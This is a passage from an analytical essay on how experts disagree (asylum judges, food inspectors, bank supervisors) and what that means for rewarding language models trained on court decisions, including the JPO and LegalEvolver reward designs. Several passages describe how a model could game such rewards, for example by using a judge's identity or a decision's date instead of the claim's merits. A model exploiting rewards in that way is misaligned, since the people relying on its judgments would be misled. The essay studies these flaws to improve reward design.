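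The most obvious way to beat the ceiling is to identify the judge. If the judges in the court of seven all rank the claims in the same order, a model that has learned this order perfectly but isn't told which judge has the case can match at most 87.1% of the decisions. If it is also given the judge's name and grant rate, it can apply that judge's own cut-off and match every decision. The extra 12.9 points come from information about the seven judges and reflect no better understanding of asylum law.

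A model could even do well without reading the claims. If the New York grant rates were spread evenly from 2% to 89%, a model could grant every claim before a judge with a rate above 50% and refuse the rest. It would match about 72% of the decisions, not far below the 80% limit for a model that reads every claim perfectly but doesn't know the judge. Training would reward this shortcut because the reward depends only on whether the model matches the judge's decision.

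Deleting the name from the file may not hide the judge's identity, since the hearing date, the courtroom or the wording of a decision could also reveal it. A developer could check by training a small model to guess the judge from the edited files. A legitimate use of the names, given enough decisions, would be to estimate how each judge would decide a given claim. The developer could then use the vote share, the proportion of judges who would grant the claim, as the label, so that it describes the whole bench instead of the one judge assigned to the case.

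### Canadian judges with the same approval rate

*Judicial Errors* (Norris, 2017) used refugee cases from Canada's Federal Court to test whether judges differ only in how generous they are. If they did, correcting for each judge's grant rate would remove their disagreement.

In Canada, a government board first decides refugee claims, and people it refuses can ask the Federal Court to review the decision. The board assigns claims to members with relevant expertise, so differences between their decisions may partly reflect the claims they receive. The court assigns judges almost at random at each of two stages. A first judge reads the papers and decides whether the claimant has an arguable case. If so, a second judge, usually a different one, holds a full hearing. In the cases from 1995 to 2012 that Norris studied, first-round judges approved 14% of claimants and second-round judges accepted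 44% of those, so about 6% succeeded overall.

The second round provides a check on the first. Suppose two first-round judges, Hazel and Rowan, each approve 14 of 100 claimants. At the full hearings, other judges accept eight of Hazel's 14 but only five of Rowan's. With enough cases, chance could not explain the difference, and since both judges drew from similar groups of claimants, Hazel must be better at picking out strong cases. This works as long as the second-round judges are more likely to accept a strong case than a weak one, even if they are sometimes wrong.

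Norris built this idea into a statistical model in which a judge approves a claim if its strength exceeds the judge's threshold plus an error that varies from case to case. The threshold measures the judge's strictness, and the spread of the errors measures their inconsistency. Norris estimates both for each judge from the second-round results and from how hearing times, such as lunchtime, affect approvals.

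According to these estimates, two first-round judges with almost equal approval rates disagree about 13.2% of claimants. Their approval rates alone would allow disagreement close to zero. Two judges who each chose 14% of claimants by lottery would disagree about 24% of them. The average judge would reject 57.6% of the claimants whom an equally strict colleague approves. Across all pairs of judges, including those with different approval rates, disagreement is 23.1%. Even if every judge were perfectly consistent, the differences in approval rates would cause disagreement about at least 8% of claimants.

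The 13.2% figure assumes that two judges who read the same file make unrelated errors. A badly written file, for example, could mislead both judges in the same way, and they would then disagree less often. Without this assumption, the model gives only a lower limit of 3.6%. Norris also surveyed refugee lawyers, whose ratings of the judges' consistency correlated weakly with the model's estimates. These judges decide whether there is an arguable case that the board's refusal was unreasonable, whereas those in New York decide whether someone is a refugee.

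Norris argues that most of the inconsistency comes from misreading files rather than from different views of the law. If different views were the main cause, some pairs of judges would share an outlook and agree more often than the model predicts, but the data showed no sign of such pairs. The test could miss differences that are too varied to produce clear pairs. When the same judge happened to hear both rounds, the second decision tended to repeat the first, which fits both explanations.

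The effect of experience is better evidence that judges misread files. Two equally strict judges in their first year on the court would disagree about an estimated 74% of the claimants that either approved. The figure falls to 54% after one year, 45% after five and 30% after ten. A heavier workload made judges less consistent only if they had less than five years' experience. In the 1974 sentencing experiment, by contrast, experienced judges disagreed about as widely as new ones. A possible reason is that practice helps judges assess a file but does not bring their views on punishment closer together.

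A developer who subtracted each judge's general severity would therefore still have a good deal of disagreement in the labels. If the remainder is mostly noise, labels from experienced judges should be better, and the average of several independent readings would be better still. If the differences in New York instead come from lasting views about whom to believe, neither step would reduce them much, because a judge who grants 2% of claims this year will probably grant about 2% next year.

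### When the grant rate moves

That last assumption may also fail. Fischman's method requires each judge's habits to stay the same over the period studied, which is plausible for one court in one year. Over the past decade it would have been badly wrong. EOIR's *Asylum Decisions* (2025), the official count from the agency that runs the American immigration courts (the Executive Office for Immigration Review), gives the number of grants and denials for each fiscal year, which ends in September:

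| Fiscal year | Grants | Denials | Grants as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 8,077 | 8,786 | 48% |
| 2020 | 14,570 | 41,474 | 26% |
| 2023 | 32,069 | 34,630 | 48% |
| 2024 | 32,384 | 38,526 | 46% |
| 2025 | 26,545 | 82,263 | 24% |

The grant rate also depends on which outcomes are counted. More than half of the 267,284 outcomes in 2025 were neither grants nor denials, mostly because the applicant abandoned the claim or the judge never ruled on it. Grants were only 10% of all outcomes that year.

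Immigration judges granted 38.2% of asylum claims in August 2024 and 19.2% a year later, according to *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) by TRAC, a nonprofit project that analyses government data. The decline began under President Biden and continued at a similar pace under President Trump. By June 2026, the grant rate was 5.5%, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026).

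Turnover among judges is part of the explanation. TRAC counts 279 judges who resigned or lost their jobs in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, equal to 38% of those employed at the end of 2024. EOIR (2026) reports that it hired more than 300 permanent judges in fiscal 2026, a record. Of the 743 judges who decided asylum cases that year up to June, only 43% had been in office before Trump's second term.

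But the judges who stayed also changed. Of the 130 TRAC followed who decided claims throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, three-quarters refused a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, with a median increase of 28 percentage points. Their cases may have changed too, since nationality, detention and legal representation all affect the results. The rules also changed. *Trump effectively ended asylum* (Romo, 2026) lists an asylum ban and new legal manoeuvres alongside the mass firings, and reports that the Supreme Court will soon consider whether some of the changes deny people due process.

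Changes over time also make judges harder to compare. In TRAC's figures up to August 2025, individual judges' grant rates ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco and from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York. These gaps are as striking as those in *Refugee Roulette*, but each rate covers up to six years and all nationalities. A judge who heard most of her cases in 2023 would look more generous than a colleague who decides cases the same way but heard most of his in 2025.

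The ceiling calculation gives a rough estimate of how this affects a reward built on older decisions. Suppose a model learned from August 2024 decisions and grants 38.2% of claims, as the judges did then. If it met the same mix of claims in June 2026, when judges granted 5.5%, it would disagree with them in at least 32.7% of cases and match them in at most about 67%. A model that refused every claim without reading it would match them in 94.5%.

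Retraining on the newest decisions would restore the model's score, but whether it would improve the model's judgment depends on why the decisions changed. If Congress or a binding court ruling has changed the law, the older labels reflect rules that no longer apply, and the developer should retire them. If the law is the same and only the judges or the pressure on them have changed, the developer has no more reason to trust the new labels than the old ones. The American changes seem to involve both, and the Supreme Court may yet reject some of the rules behind the 2026 decisions. A developer could record the law in force with every label and use only decisions made under the same rules. Mixing years without doing this would teach the model to use the date as a clue to the answer, as it might use a judge's name, though neither has anything to do with the claimant.

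The newer decisions would also look like a better answer key by the usual measures. When judges grant only 5.5% of claims, two randomly chosen judges with comparable caseloads can disagree about at most roughly 10% of them, compared with at least 28.8% for the New York claims of 2003. The accuracy ceiling is at least 94.5%, because refusing every claim would match that share of the decisions. Both figures would be the same even if every additional refusal had been a mistake.

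## Food inspectors and bank supervisors applying the same rules

Immigration judges' grant rates give only bounds on how often the judges disagree. The health department of King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, could count disagreements directly because it sent two food inspectors into the same kitchens. Federal and state bank supervisors in the United States take turns examining the same banks, which allows a different comparison. Both groups applied shared written rules, but the disagreements within each group had different causes.

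### Two inspectors in one kitchen

Ho (2017), in *Does Peer Review Work?*, reports a trial in which a randomly chosen half of the county's food inspectors reviewed each other's work while the other half worked as before. For 16 weeks, each inspector in the first group spent one day a week with a randomly chosen partner. *Three Health Inspectors Walk Into a Bar* (Elias, 2017), a set of slides by the county manager who led the trial with Ho, describes the rules. The pairs visited full-service restaurants outside both partners' usual areas and took turns leading the inspection. Each inspector scored the health code violations separately before the partners compared forms.

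Ho's headline finding is that inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time. Ho and Elias (2019) explain in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* that the inspectors cited major code items differently in 60% of inspections. The figure is therefore the share of visits with at least one difference, not the share of violations in dispute. Suppose a form has 50 items and two inspectors agree on each of them 98% of the time. If their disagreements are unrelated, they will differ on at least one item in 64% of visits (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

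The results for individual violations fit this reading. In *Improving the Reliability of Food Safety Disclosure*, Ashwood, Elias and Ho (2021) analysed 378 paired inspections with 52 possible violations each, or 19,656 comparisons. For each violation, the two inspectors disagreed in at most about 14% of visits.

A developer using these forms as an answer key would have to choose between the two ways of counting. If the reward required every major item to match, a model as good as a trained inspector would receive it in only about 40% of visits. If the reward counted matches item by item, the same model would score very highly, but so would a model that left the form blank, because most violations are rare.

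### Which violations divided the inspectors

The health code separates critical violations, which are more directly linked to illness, from non-critical ones. Inspectors agreed more about the critical ones. Ashwood and colleagues estimate that, among violations that inspectors cited equally often, the odds of agreement were about 1.8 times as high for a critical violation as for a non-critical one.

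Accounts of the trial differ slightly on why inspectors disagreed. *Two heads are better than one* (2016), a post on the health department's blog, Public Health Insider, reports that inspectors generally agreed about the risks but documented them differently. In an essay published the same year, Ho and Elias write that inspectors also disagreed about how large a risk was and how the code applied to it. In one Seattle restaurant, for example, two inspectors watched someone make Caesar dressing with raw eggs and disagreed about whether it was a violation. The essay's account seems more likely, because the department had an obvious reason to reassure diners and the federal model food code runs to nearly 800 pages.

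The inspectors discussed such differences in weekly meetings, which they called huddles. Elias later recreated one for a conference, using the rule that lets a restaurant keep food without heating or chilling it for up to four hours. The rule has five requirements:

- The food is a working supply for the cooks or is ready to eat straight away.
- The restaurant has written procedures.
- The food starts at 41°F if cold or 135°F if hot.
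- Someone has marked it with a time.
- Staff serve it or throw it away within four hours.

For each scenario, the group had to decide what the rule required and whether the inspector had any discretion. In one, a school puts out a salad bar at 11 a.m. and throws away the leftovers at noon. Its procedures are posted on the wall, but the canned beans came from a shelf at room temperature. Elias says this is a violation and the inspector has no discretion, even though the beans are served for only an hour, because the food must start at the right temperature.

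In another scenario, a restaurant marks its cooked meats correctly and says that it discards any leftovers, but the manager can't find the written procedures. Inspectors have not found the restaurant using the rule before. The inspector has some discretion and could mark the restaurant as compliant, with a note that it must have the procedures by the next inspection.

This is more useful for a reward than a corrected answer key. Unlike Fischman's asylum figures, it shows which cases the rule leaves open. A reward could require "violation" for the beans and accept either answer for the meats, provided a finding of compliance came with the note.

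### What peer review changed

Ho compared more than 28,000 inspections that members of the two groups later carried out alone. Peer review raised the number of violations that inspectors cited by 17% to 19%, and it appeared to reduce the differences between inspectors. The average can rise without those differences shrinking. Suppose three inspectors cite an average of two, four and six violations per visit. If the most lenient one starts citing four, the group's average rises by about 17% and the gap between the strictest and the most lenient is halved. If all three instead cite 0.67 more violations, the average rises by the same amount but the gap doesn't change.

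King County resembled the first case, because the increase came from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite violations. They may have noticed more problems, or they may have started writing down problems they used to deal with in conversation. The owner of a fast-food chain told Ho and Elias that inspectors had often given only verbal advice. Nobody had an independent count of the violations in these restaurants, so the trial is better evidence that the inspectors became more consistent with each other than that they became more accurate.

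The trial also can't show how much of the effect came from discussion, because the department used the paired inspections to identify confusing violations, then wrote guidance on them and trained the same inspectors. A developer copying the method should probably copy the whole sequence: collect separate judgments, discuss the differences, rewrite the unclear instructions, and measure agreement again on new cases that people judge alone. If experts label cases only after talking, they may agree only because they followed the most confident person. The developer should also keep the original labels, as they are the only record of how far the experts differed.

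Elias estimates that peer review raised the time each inspector spends on professional development from 145 to 189 hours a year. The inspectors liked the peer review, and the county made it permanent. Federal judges in Detroit, Chicago and Brooklyn had tried something similar in the 1960s, meeting weekly to discuss sentences. A Detroit judge reported that the meetings affected a third of his court's sentencing decisions.

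In *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness*, Ho and Sherman (2017) review the evidence on public agencies and conclude that ongoing methods such as peer review seem to work better than audits and appeals, though they found few rigorous studies. Ho and Ouellette (2020) later reported an experiment with patent examiners in *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government*. Peer review made the examiners search the scientific literature more, but the results were much weaker and the costs much higher than earlier work had suggested.

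### Strictness that follows the inspector

Substantial differences between inspectors remained after peer review, and confusion about particular rules did not explain all of them. When the county moved its inspectors to new areas, their average scores for critical violations changed little. Ashwood and colleagues conclude that differences between inspectors were far larger than differences between neighbourhoods. Inspectors therefore have something like a judge's general severity, as well as specific disagreements such as those over eggs and salad bars.

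The county allowed for differences in inspectors' strictness when it began to post ratings in restaurant windows in 2017. It averages each restaurant's critical violations over its last four routine inspections and ranks the result against other restaurants in the same ZIP code. Since inspectors mostly work by ZIP code, a lenient inspector's restaurants are compared mainly with each other. A developer could rank labels within each expert's caseload in the same way, but this would also remove any real differences between the caseloads.

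After the new ratings began, inspectors cited fewer critical violations, although a separate team of contractors, who watched for risky practices without reporting to the restaurants, found no appreciable change in those practices. Ho and Elias think the inspectors had become more reluctant to write violations. The code had not changed, but a citation could now lower a restaurant's rating. Experts may therefore give different labels in a research exercise than they would if their labels affected someone.

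### Two supervisors for one bank

Bank supervisors also face such pressures, which vary with the agency that employs them. State governments charter many American banks, but a federal agency also supervises these banks. The Federal Reserve supervises those that belong to the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures customers' deposits, supervises the rest. A 1994 law meant to spare banks two examinations a year led the state and federal agencies to take turns, usually every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks.

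Each examination ends with a CAMELS rating from 1 (fewest concerns) to 5 (most). The name stands for the rating's six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Supervisors have at least moderate concern about a bank rated 3 or worse. A downgrade can raise what the bank pays for deposit insurance and keep it from opening branches or merging.

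Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used the rotation as a natural experiment on examinations from 1996 to early 2011. Comparing supervisors is normally difficult because banks can choose them. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to a different federal supervisor in 2007 as its existing ones grew more critical. Under the rotation, the calendar decides who examines a bank. The researchers could therefore estimate:

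rating = the bank's usual level + the level for that quarter + d × (1 if the supervisor is federal, 0 if state)

The first term removes lasting differences between banks, and the second removes changes that affect all banks at once, such as a recession. The remaining term, d, is the effect of sending a federal supervisor to the same bank. It was positive for the overall rating and all six components, so federal supervisors gave worse ratings. The effect was about a third of the standard deviation of a bank's own ratings over time for the Federal Reserve, and about a fifth for the FDIC.

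The raw counts are easier to picture:

| | Share of downgrades by the federal supervisor | Share of upgrades by the federal supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Banks shared by the Federal Reserve and a state | 76% | 43% |
| Banks shared by the FDIC and a state | 65% | 58% |

Federal supervisors made about three times as many downgrades as state supervisors in the first group and almost twice as many in the much larger second group. The FDIC also made more of the upgrades, so it was partly quicker to change a rating in either direction. State supervisors didn't systematically reverse the federal downgrades when their turn came. They may have been persuaded, or found it awkward to overrule a federal agency. In either case, the second label on a bank depends on the first, unlike the inspectors' forms, which were independent of each other.

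### Why the states were more lenient

Agarwal and colleagues mainly suspect that state agencies depend on the banks they supervise. Most states pay for supervision with fees that rise with a bank's size, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC do not charge for these examinations. A large bank can also move to another supervisor more easily. If fees matter, states should be especially lenient with large banks, and the researchers found that they were. The gap between federal and state ratings was wider for the largest quarter of banks in a state, by about a third of the average gap.

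Lack of resources explains less. States with more examiners per bank were more lenient, as were states with more experienced examiners. States that spent less on training also seemed more lenient, but that difference could have been due to chance. The researchers suggest that experienced examiners may grow close to the banks or hope to work for them. Experienced examiners may instead know the local banks well enough to see that a milder rating is justified, and these figures can't be used to distinguish the two explanations. The researchers call their evidence on causes far from conclusive.

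They also found that banks later failed more often in states where the gap between federal and state ratings was wide. An increase of one standard deviation in the gap was associated with a failure rate about 40% higher than the average across states. Strict supervision might have done harm by making banks lend less, but the researchers found no effect on the growth of new loans.

The link with failures is suggestive, but the rotation doesn't support it the way it supports the ratings findings. The calendar determined which agency examined a bank in a given year, but lenient supervisors weren't randomly distributed across states. A collapse in local property prices, for example, could cause many banks to fail and also give the two agencies more to disagree about. Agarwal and colleagues say that interpreting the link as causal would require strong assumptions.

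### The state supervisors' reply

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the professional association of state regulators, complained in a letter to the working paper's authors that they had consulted no state regulator and did not understand how examinations work (CSBS 2012). According to CSBS, state and federal examiners share their findings throughout, whichever agency is leading. In a joint examination they decide the rating together, so it belongs to neither agency alone. CSBS added that supervisors can change a rating between examinations, and often did so during the financial crisis.

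These corrections are fair, but they don't explain the gap. Sharing findings should bring ratings closer together, so fully independent examiners might have differed even more. Agarwal and colleagues report that their results held when they excluded banks in the size range that the FDIC and the states examine jointly. The gap was wider in the crisis of 2007–09 but also clear in 2000–06, when examiners had less reason to change ratings quickly.

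CSBS also argues that taking turns cannot replicate two simultaneous examinations, because a bank changes between visits and a weakness that one examiner finds may cause damage only later. That is a serious problem for any single bank. Across thousands of banks on different schedules, though, banks should deteriorate during a state's turn about as often as during a federal one.

CSBS makes a stronger argument when it denies that a harsher rating is a more accurate one. It says that ratings require judgment and that state supervisors understand local conditions a national agency may miss. It also rejects the suggestion that banks had captured its members, pointing out that the largest banks, which needed public rescue, were under federal supervision. CSBS calls the charge wholly unsupported, but this is an overstatement because the results on bank size support it indirectly. Both sides have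 a stake in the dispute, since CSBS represents the state agencies and two of the four researchers worked at Federal Reserve banks.

### Pooling the labels of two agencies

Suppose a developer trains a model to rate banks on all these examinations together. To simplify, assume that many borderline banks have similar accounts, and that federal supervisors rate them 3 while state supervisors rate them 2. If the model is rewarded only for matching the label exactly, it will learn to rate all of these banks 3 when 51% of the labels are federal, and 2 when 49% are. A squared-error reward would push it towards 2.5, a rating that neither agency gives. The outcome depends on how many files each agency supplied, which is a poor reason to choose one policy over another.

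More labels would not remove such a stable difference, and discussion may not help much either. According to CSBS, the agencies already discuss their conclusions and final ratings regularly, and the gap has persisted. Two inspectors who disagree about canned beans can look up the rule and one of them can change her mind, but an examiner whose agency depends on fees from large banks has the same incentives after a discussion as before it.

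A developer therefore has good reason to record which agency gave each rating and keep the two policies separate. If the model is meant to predict what a particular agency would decide, the agency's name can properly be included in the question, unlike a judge's name in an asylum case. If the model is meant to rate banks well, someone must choose a policy and defend the choice. For food inspections, discussion and clearer rules could do more to reduce disagreement, though the ratings would still need some correction for each inspector's strictness.

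### Checking labels against what happens next

Bank ratings have an advantage over most normative labels, because they are partly predictions. A bad rating implies that the bank is at greater risk, and banks either fail or survive. Other labels in law and regulation have weaker tests:

| Label | Later event | What the event can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Bank downgrade | The bank fails | How much risk is acceptable |
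| Food safety violation | A customer falls ill | Whether the rule was broken |
| Asylum refusal | The person suffers persecution after returning | What would have happened to people who were allowed to stay |
| Prison sentence | The person commits another crime | How much punishment the first crime deserved |

Even where the later event is relevant, it may be too rare to help much in judging a single label. Ashwood and colleagues compared scores from 57 restaurants with probable or confirmed outbreaks of foodborne illness against 51,757 other scores. The outbreak scores averaged 18.4 points for critical violations and the others 10.0, so inspectors were noticing a real difference. But a cut-off low enough to catch half of the outbreaks would also have flagged 33% to 39% of the other scores, or roughly 600 to 700 false alarms for each outbreak caught.

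A harder problem arises when a label changes the event it is meant to predict. Agarwal and colleagues found that banks under federal supervision held more capital and reported more bad loans and lower profits, which is consistent with supervisors making them deal with their problems. Some of these changes began before the federal examiners arrived, because banks knew which supervisor would examine them next. If a downgrade leads a bank to fix its problems and it survives, the downgrade will look like a mistake.

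Imagine 100 banks, of which 20 will fail if nobody intervenes. A careful supervisor downgrades 30 of them, including 18 of the 20, and corrective action then saves 15 of those 18:

| | Downgraded | Not downgraded |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | 30 | 70 |
| Would fail without intervention | 18 | 2 |
| Actually fail | 3 | 2 |

Suppose a reward gives one point for each downgraded bank that fails and one for each bank that survives without a downgrade. Without any intervention, the supervisor's ratings would have earned 18 + 68 = 86 points. Because the warnings worked, the ratings earn only 3 + 68 = 71. A supervisor who downgraded nobody and let all 20 banks fail would earn 80. A model trained on this reward would learn not to downgrade banks that a warning could have saved.

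The bias can also run the other way. A downgrade can raise a bank's insurance costs and make it harder to borrow from the Federal Reserve, so it could in principle push a weak bank into the predicted failure. Outcomes are a safer test of predictions that nobody acted on. Developers could have a model rate old files and compare its ratings with what happened, but supervisors may have intervened at those banks too.

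Outcomes can test a whole policy more reliably than they can test a single label, if chance or a fixed schedule decides where the policy applies. King County phased in its restaurant ratings so that researchers could compare areas with and without them. After 18 months, the researchers found no appreciable effect on foodborne illness or hospital admissions. This result is evidence about the rating system, but it can't show whether any particular inspector's judgment was right.

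## Language models trained on court decisions

Courts publish many decisions, most with a description of the facts, so developers have begun to use them to test and reward language models. An early proposal, *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023), starts from the difficulty of telling an AI system what one wants. A client who asks an automated adviser to maximise her expected wealth at retirement may get a reckless portfolio, and no list of further instructions could cover every situation. Between people, the law handles this problem with broad standards such as fiduciary duty, the duty to act loyally and carefully in someone else's interest. This standard is vague, but courts have applied it to many situations, and a model could learn what the standard requires from their opinions.

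Nay turned US court opinions into thousands of test labels about fiduciary duty. OpenAI's newest model at the time got 78% right, its predecessor 73%, and a model from 2020 only 27%, which was worse than guessing. Nay also proposed training models on legal data and called this "reinforcement learning with legal feedback". But vague standards such as fiduciary duty give judges the most room to disagree, and an opinion records how one court applied the standard.

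### Scoring a criminal judgment

*JPO* (Juris Policy Optimization), by Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), is a detailed example of such a reward for Chinese criminal cases. They collected 2024–2026 judgments from China's public database of court decisions. Their model takes the facts of a case and predicts the relevant articles of the criminal law, the charge and the prison term. Its explanations have four sections, on the facts, the law, the charge and the sentence.

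The model first imitated 239,515 worked examples, whose explanations came from a larger model that had seen the court's judgment. It then went through reinforcement learning on 9,691 cases, with this reward:

reward = 0.75 × legal accuracy + 0.0625 × structure + 0.1875 × consistency

Legal accuracy combines four scores, for the format of the answer, the articles, the charge and the sentence. The article score is:

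(correct articles cited ÷ all articles cited) × (correct articles cited ÷ all articles in the judgment)

The first fraction falls if the model cites too many articles, and the second falls if it misses some. The same formula applies to charges. For the sentence, the score is:

exp(−3 × |predicted term − recorded term| ÷ recorded term)

An exact match earns 1, an error of 10% earns 0.74, and an error of 50% earns 0.22.

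The structure score checks that all four sections are present and long enough. The consistency score averages three checks. The first uses a simple statistical model to estimate how well the articles of law fit the facts. The second uses a table that gives an article 2 points if it directly governs the charge, 1 if it is indirectly relevant and 0 if it is unrelated. The third uses a bell curve fitted to past sentences for the same charge to measure how typical the predicted sentence is.

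Suppose the court applied one article, convicted the defendant of intentional injury and imposed 12 months. The model cites that article and an irrelevant one, names the right charge and predicts 18 months. Assume that the four parts of legal accuracy count equally, and that the statistical checks give the values shown:

| Part of the reward | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Correct layout | 1.00 |
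| Articles | 1/2 × 1/1 | 0.50 |
| Charge | 1/1 × 1/1 | 1.00 |
| Sentence | exp(−3 × 6/12) | 0.22 |
| **Legal accuracy** | Average of the four scores above | **0.68** |
| **Structure** | Four sections of sufficient length | **1.00** |
| Articles fit the facts | Average of 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Charge fits the articles | (2 + 0) ÷ (2 × 2) | 0.50 |
| Sentence fits the charge | Assumed | 0.90 |
| **Consistency** | Average of the three checks above | **0.62** |

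The total reward is about 0.69. If the case had gone to a judge who imposed 18 months, the same answer would have received 0.83.

### What the model learned

Reinforcement learning improved every part of the prediction. For a model with seven billion parameters, the F1 score (which combines the two fractions above into a number between 0 and 1) rose from 0.893 to 0.937 for articles and from 0.871 to 0.928 for charges. The average sentence score rose from 0.422 to 0.551, the score for a single prediction that is about 20% off. The gains were similar on an older set of Chinese cases not used for training.

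The consistency checks mattered most for sentences. When Kang and colleagues removed them from the reward of a smaller model, the sentence score fell from 0.536 to 0.481, while the scores for articles and charges fell by only about 0.01. This makes sense if sentences vary for reasons that a model can't find in the file. Predicting close to the usual term for the charge would then raise the average score, even if the judges who gave unusual sentences had good reasons for them.

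The task is also easier than a judge's because the description of the facts comes from the judgment itself, after the court has decided which witnesses to believe. If the asylum officers Alder and Birch had disagreed about a changed date, a model trained this way would receive only the accepted version of events.

Three legal experts rated the explanations for 800 cases without knowing which model had written them. They found the reasoning about the sentence satisfactory in 70% of cases after reinforcement learning, up from 47% before. The experts agreed fairly closely (kappa = 0.73). Their ratings usefully supplement the comparison with the court's decision, since an expert can approve of reasoning that leads to a different sentence.

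The explanations used in the first stage of training are more worrying. In early experiments, the larger model that wrote them often reasoned backwards from the verdict it had been given. Kang and colleagues then told it to work forwards from the facts. To test the effect, their legal collaborators changed one decisive fact, such as the amount of drugs, in each of 500 cases. The model trained on the new explanations changed its answer in the legally expected direction 83% of the time, compared with 60% for the model trained on the old ones. That is a real improvement, but the larger model was still given the verdict, so it could probably have written an equally tidy explanation for a sentence that most judges would reject.

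### One recorded judgment per case

JPO treats the recorded judgment as the only correct one. It gives partial credit for a sentence close to the recorded term, but contains no information about what other judges would have imposed. The bell curve draws on many judges, but they decided different cases, so it can't separate disagreement between judges from differences between crimes.

The sentence formula divides the error by the recorded term, which is a natural way to compare short and long sentences but would also teach the model to side with lenient judges. A prediction six months above a 12-month sentence receives a reward of 0.22, while one six months below an 18-month sentence receives 0.37. If half the judges would impose 12 months and half 18, the model's average reward would be 0.68 for answering 12, 0.61 for 18 and 0.54 for 15. With the five invented sentences used earlier (12,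 14, 30, 48 and 96 months), the best answer under this formula is 14 months, although the median is 30 and the mean is 40.

*LegalEvolver* (Yang, Tan et al., 2026) trains a model to search statutes, precedents, judicial interpretations and sentencing guidelines before it predicts a judgment. In one of the paper's examples, a defendant borrows someone's phone and runs off with it. The main issue is what the owner intended when handing over the phone, which separates fraud from theft, and a search for "elements of the crime of fraud" misses it.

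The researchers have the model try each case several times to teach it to search better. They rank an attempt highest if it matches the court's articles, charge and sentence, lower if only the sentence is wrong, and lowest if the articles or charge are wrong. Another language model compares better and worse attempts at the same case and writes criteria for a good search. The researchers add these criteria to the reward and revise them as the model improves. On 1,000 test cases with a single defendant, the model predicted the charge correctly in 79.4% and the prison term in 22.1%. This was a small gain over standard GRPO, which rewarded only the outcome and reached 78.2% and 21.2%.

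LegalEvolver also treats the recorded judgment as the only correct one, both in the final score and when comparing the model's own attempts. Of the first 9,143 comparisons, 5,285 were between an attempt that matched the whole judgment and one that missed only the sentence. Another judge might have imposed the "wrong" sentence, in which case the losing attempt's search may have been just as good. Yang and colleagues check their criteria on held-out comparisons, which should remove many accidental patterns but not a tendency that runs through all the judgments, such as giving little weight to confessions.

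### Split votes at the European Court of Human Rights

Some courts record disagreement among their judges. The European Court of Human Rights decides whether states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Committees of three judges handle cases under well-established law, a Chamber of seven hears others, and a Grand Chamber of 17 hears cases referred to it. The conclusion of a judgment gives the vote on each alleged violation, for example "by nine votes to eight".

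Xu, Santosh and colleagues, who also studied the two human-rights lawyers, turned these votes into a dataset in *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (2024). They wrote search patterns to extract the votes from the court's public database. They compared the results with 20 cases they had read by hand, corrected the patterns and repeated the check with 20 more. The F1 score rose from 0.81 to 0.98.

The dataset covers about 11,000 cases and 17,604 alleged violations, and the judges split on about 7% of them. In roughly 60% of the split Chamber votes, only one judge dissented. If every split were six to one, two randomly chosen judges from the same panel would disagree about 2% of the alleged violations, because only 6 of the 21 pairs disagree in such a vote. For the New York asylum judges, the rate of disagreement between pairs was at least 28.8%.

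The European judges may not be as united as this suggests. They discuss a case before they vote, so their votes are not independent, as the food inspectors' separate forms were. The panel also includes the judge from the accused state, and legal scholars have found that these judges dissent more often than their colleagues when the court finds a violation. A six-to-one vote therefore doesn't mean that a seventh of the whole court would have dissented.

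Xu and colleagues divide the causes of disagreement into those related to the case and those related to the judges. Causes related to the case include complicated accounts of the facts, contested social or political contexts, and open rules, which could also divide Alder and Birch. Causes related to the judges include carelessness, values, different legal cultures, and changes over time in the judges' views or the case law. The researchers expect carelessness to be rare at this court.

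They tested some of these causes by comparing how evenly the judges divided in different kinds of split vote. Their measure, entropy, is 0 for a unanimous vote, 0.41 for six to one and 0.69 for an even split:

| Feature of the case | Average entropy without it | Average entropy with it |
|---|---|---|
| The accused state is in western, northern or southern Europe | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| The applicant is vulnerable | 0.50 | 0.62 |
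| The court listed it as a "key case" | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| The Grand Chamber decided it | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The researchers conclude that the social and political context matters more than uncertainty about the law, but their figures are too weak to support this. The difference between groups of states is tiny. For vulnerable applicants, the reported p-value is 0.006, but the test statistic printed beside it (1.89) corresponds to about 0.06. "Key cases" are also a doubtful measure of legal uncertainty. The researchers acknowledge that the court chooses these cases after deciding them and may prefer ones on which it agreed. A developer can therefore use this dataset to learn how much the judges disagreed, but can't reliably learn why they did.

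### Model confidence and the vote share

Xu and colleagues then tested whether a model could identify which cases had divided the judges. They used LegalBERT, a small language model trained on legal texts, to predict violations from the facts and the list of alleged violations. Its F1 score was 69% on unanimous votes and 54% on split ones, so the split cases were harder for the model too. Among the split cases, however, there was almost no correlation (−0.07) between how hard a case was for the model and how evenly the judges had divided.

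LegalBERT's predicted probabilities of a violation were also far from the share of judges who found one, by an average of 41 percentage points on split votes. For example, a model is 41 points off if it predicts a 45% chance of a violation and six of seven judges (86%) find one. A model that always predicted 50% would never be more than 36 points off on a split vote by seven judges.

Training the model on vote shares instead of final outcomes hardly helped. The average distance on split votes stayed at about 41 points, and the F1 score on them fell to 46%. The method changed few labels, since about 93% were unanimous.

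The researchers also tried temperature scaling, which here moved all the model's probabilities towards 50%. This cut the distance on split votes to 28 points but raised it on unanimous ones from 25 to 37. It also reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 24 points to 3. A model's confidence can therefore closely match its accuracy without reflecting how often judges agree. The model may have low confidence in a case because it has not learned a rule that every judge finds clear.

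Current language models are far larger than LegalBERT and might do better. The test is still useful if developers score unanimous and split cases separately. If they scored only split cases, a model could improve its score by being vague about everything.

### A model that stops answering

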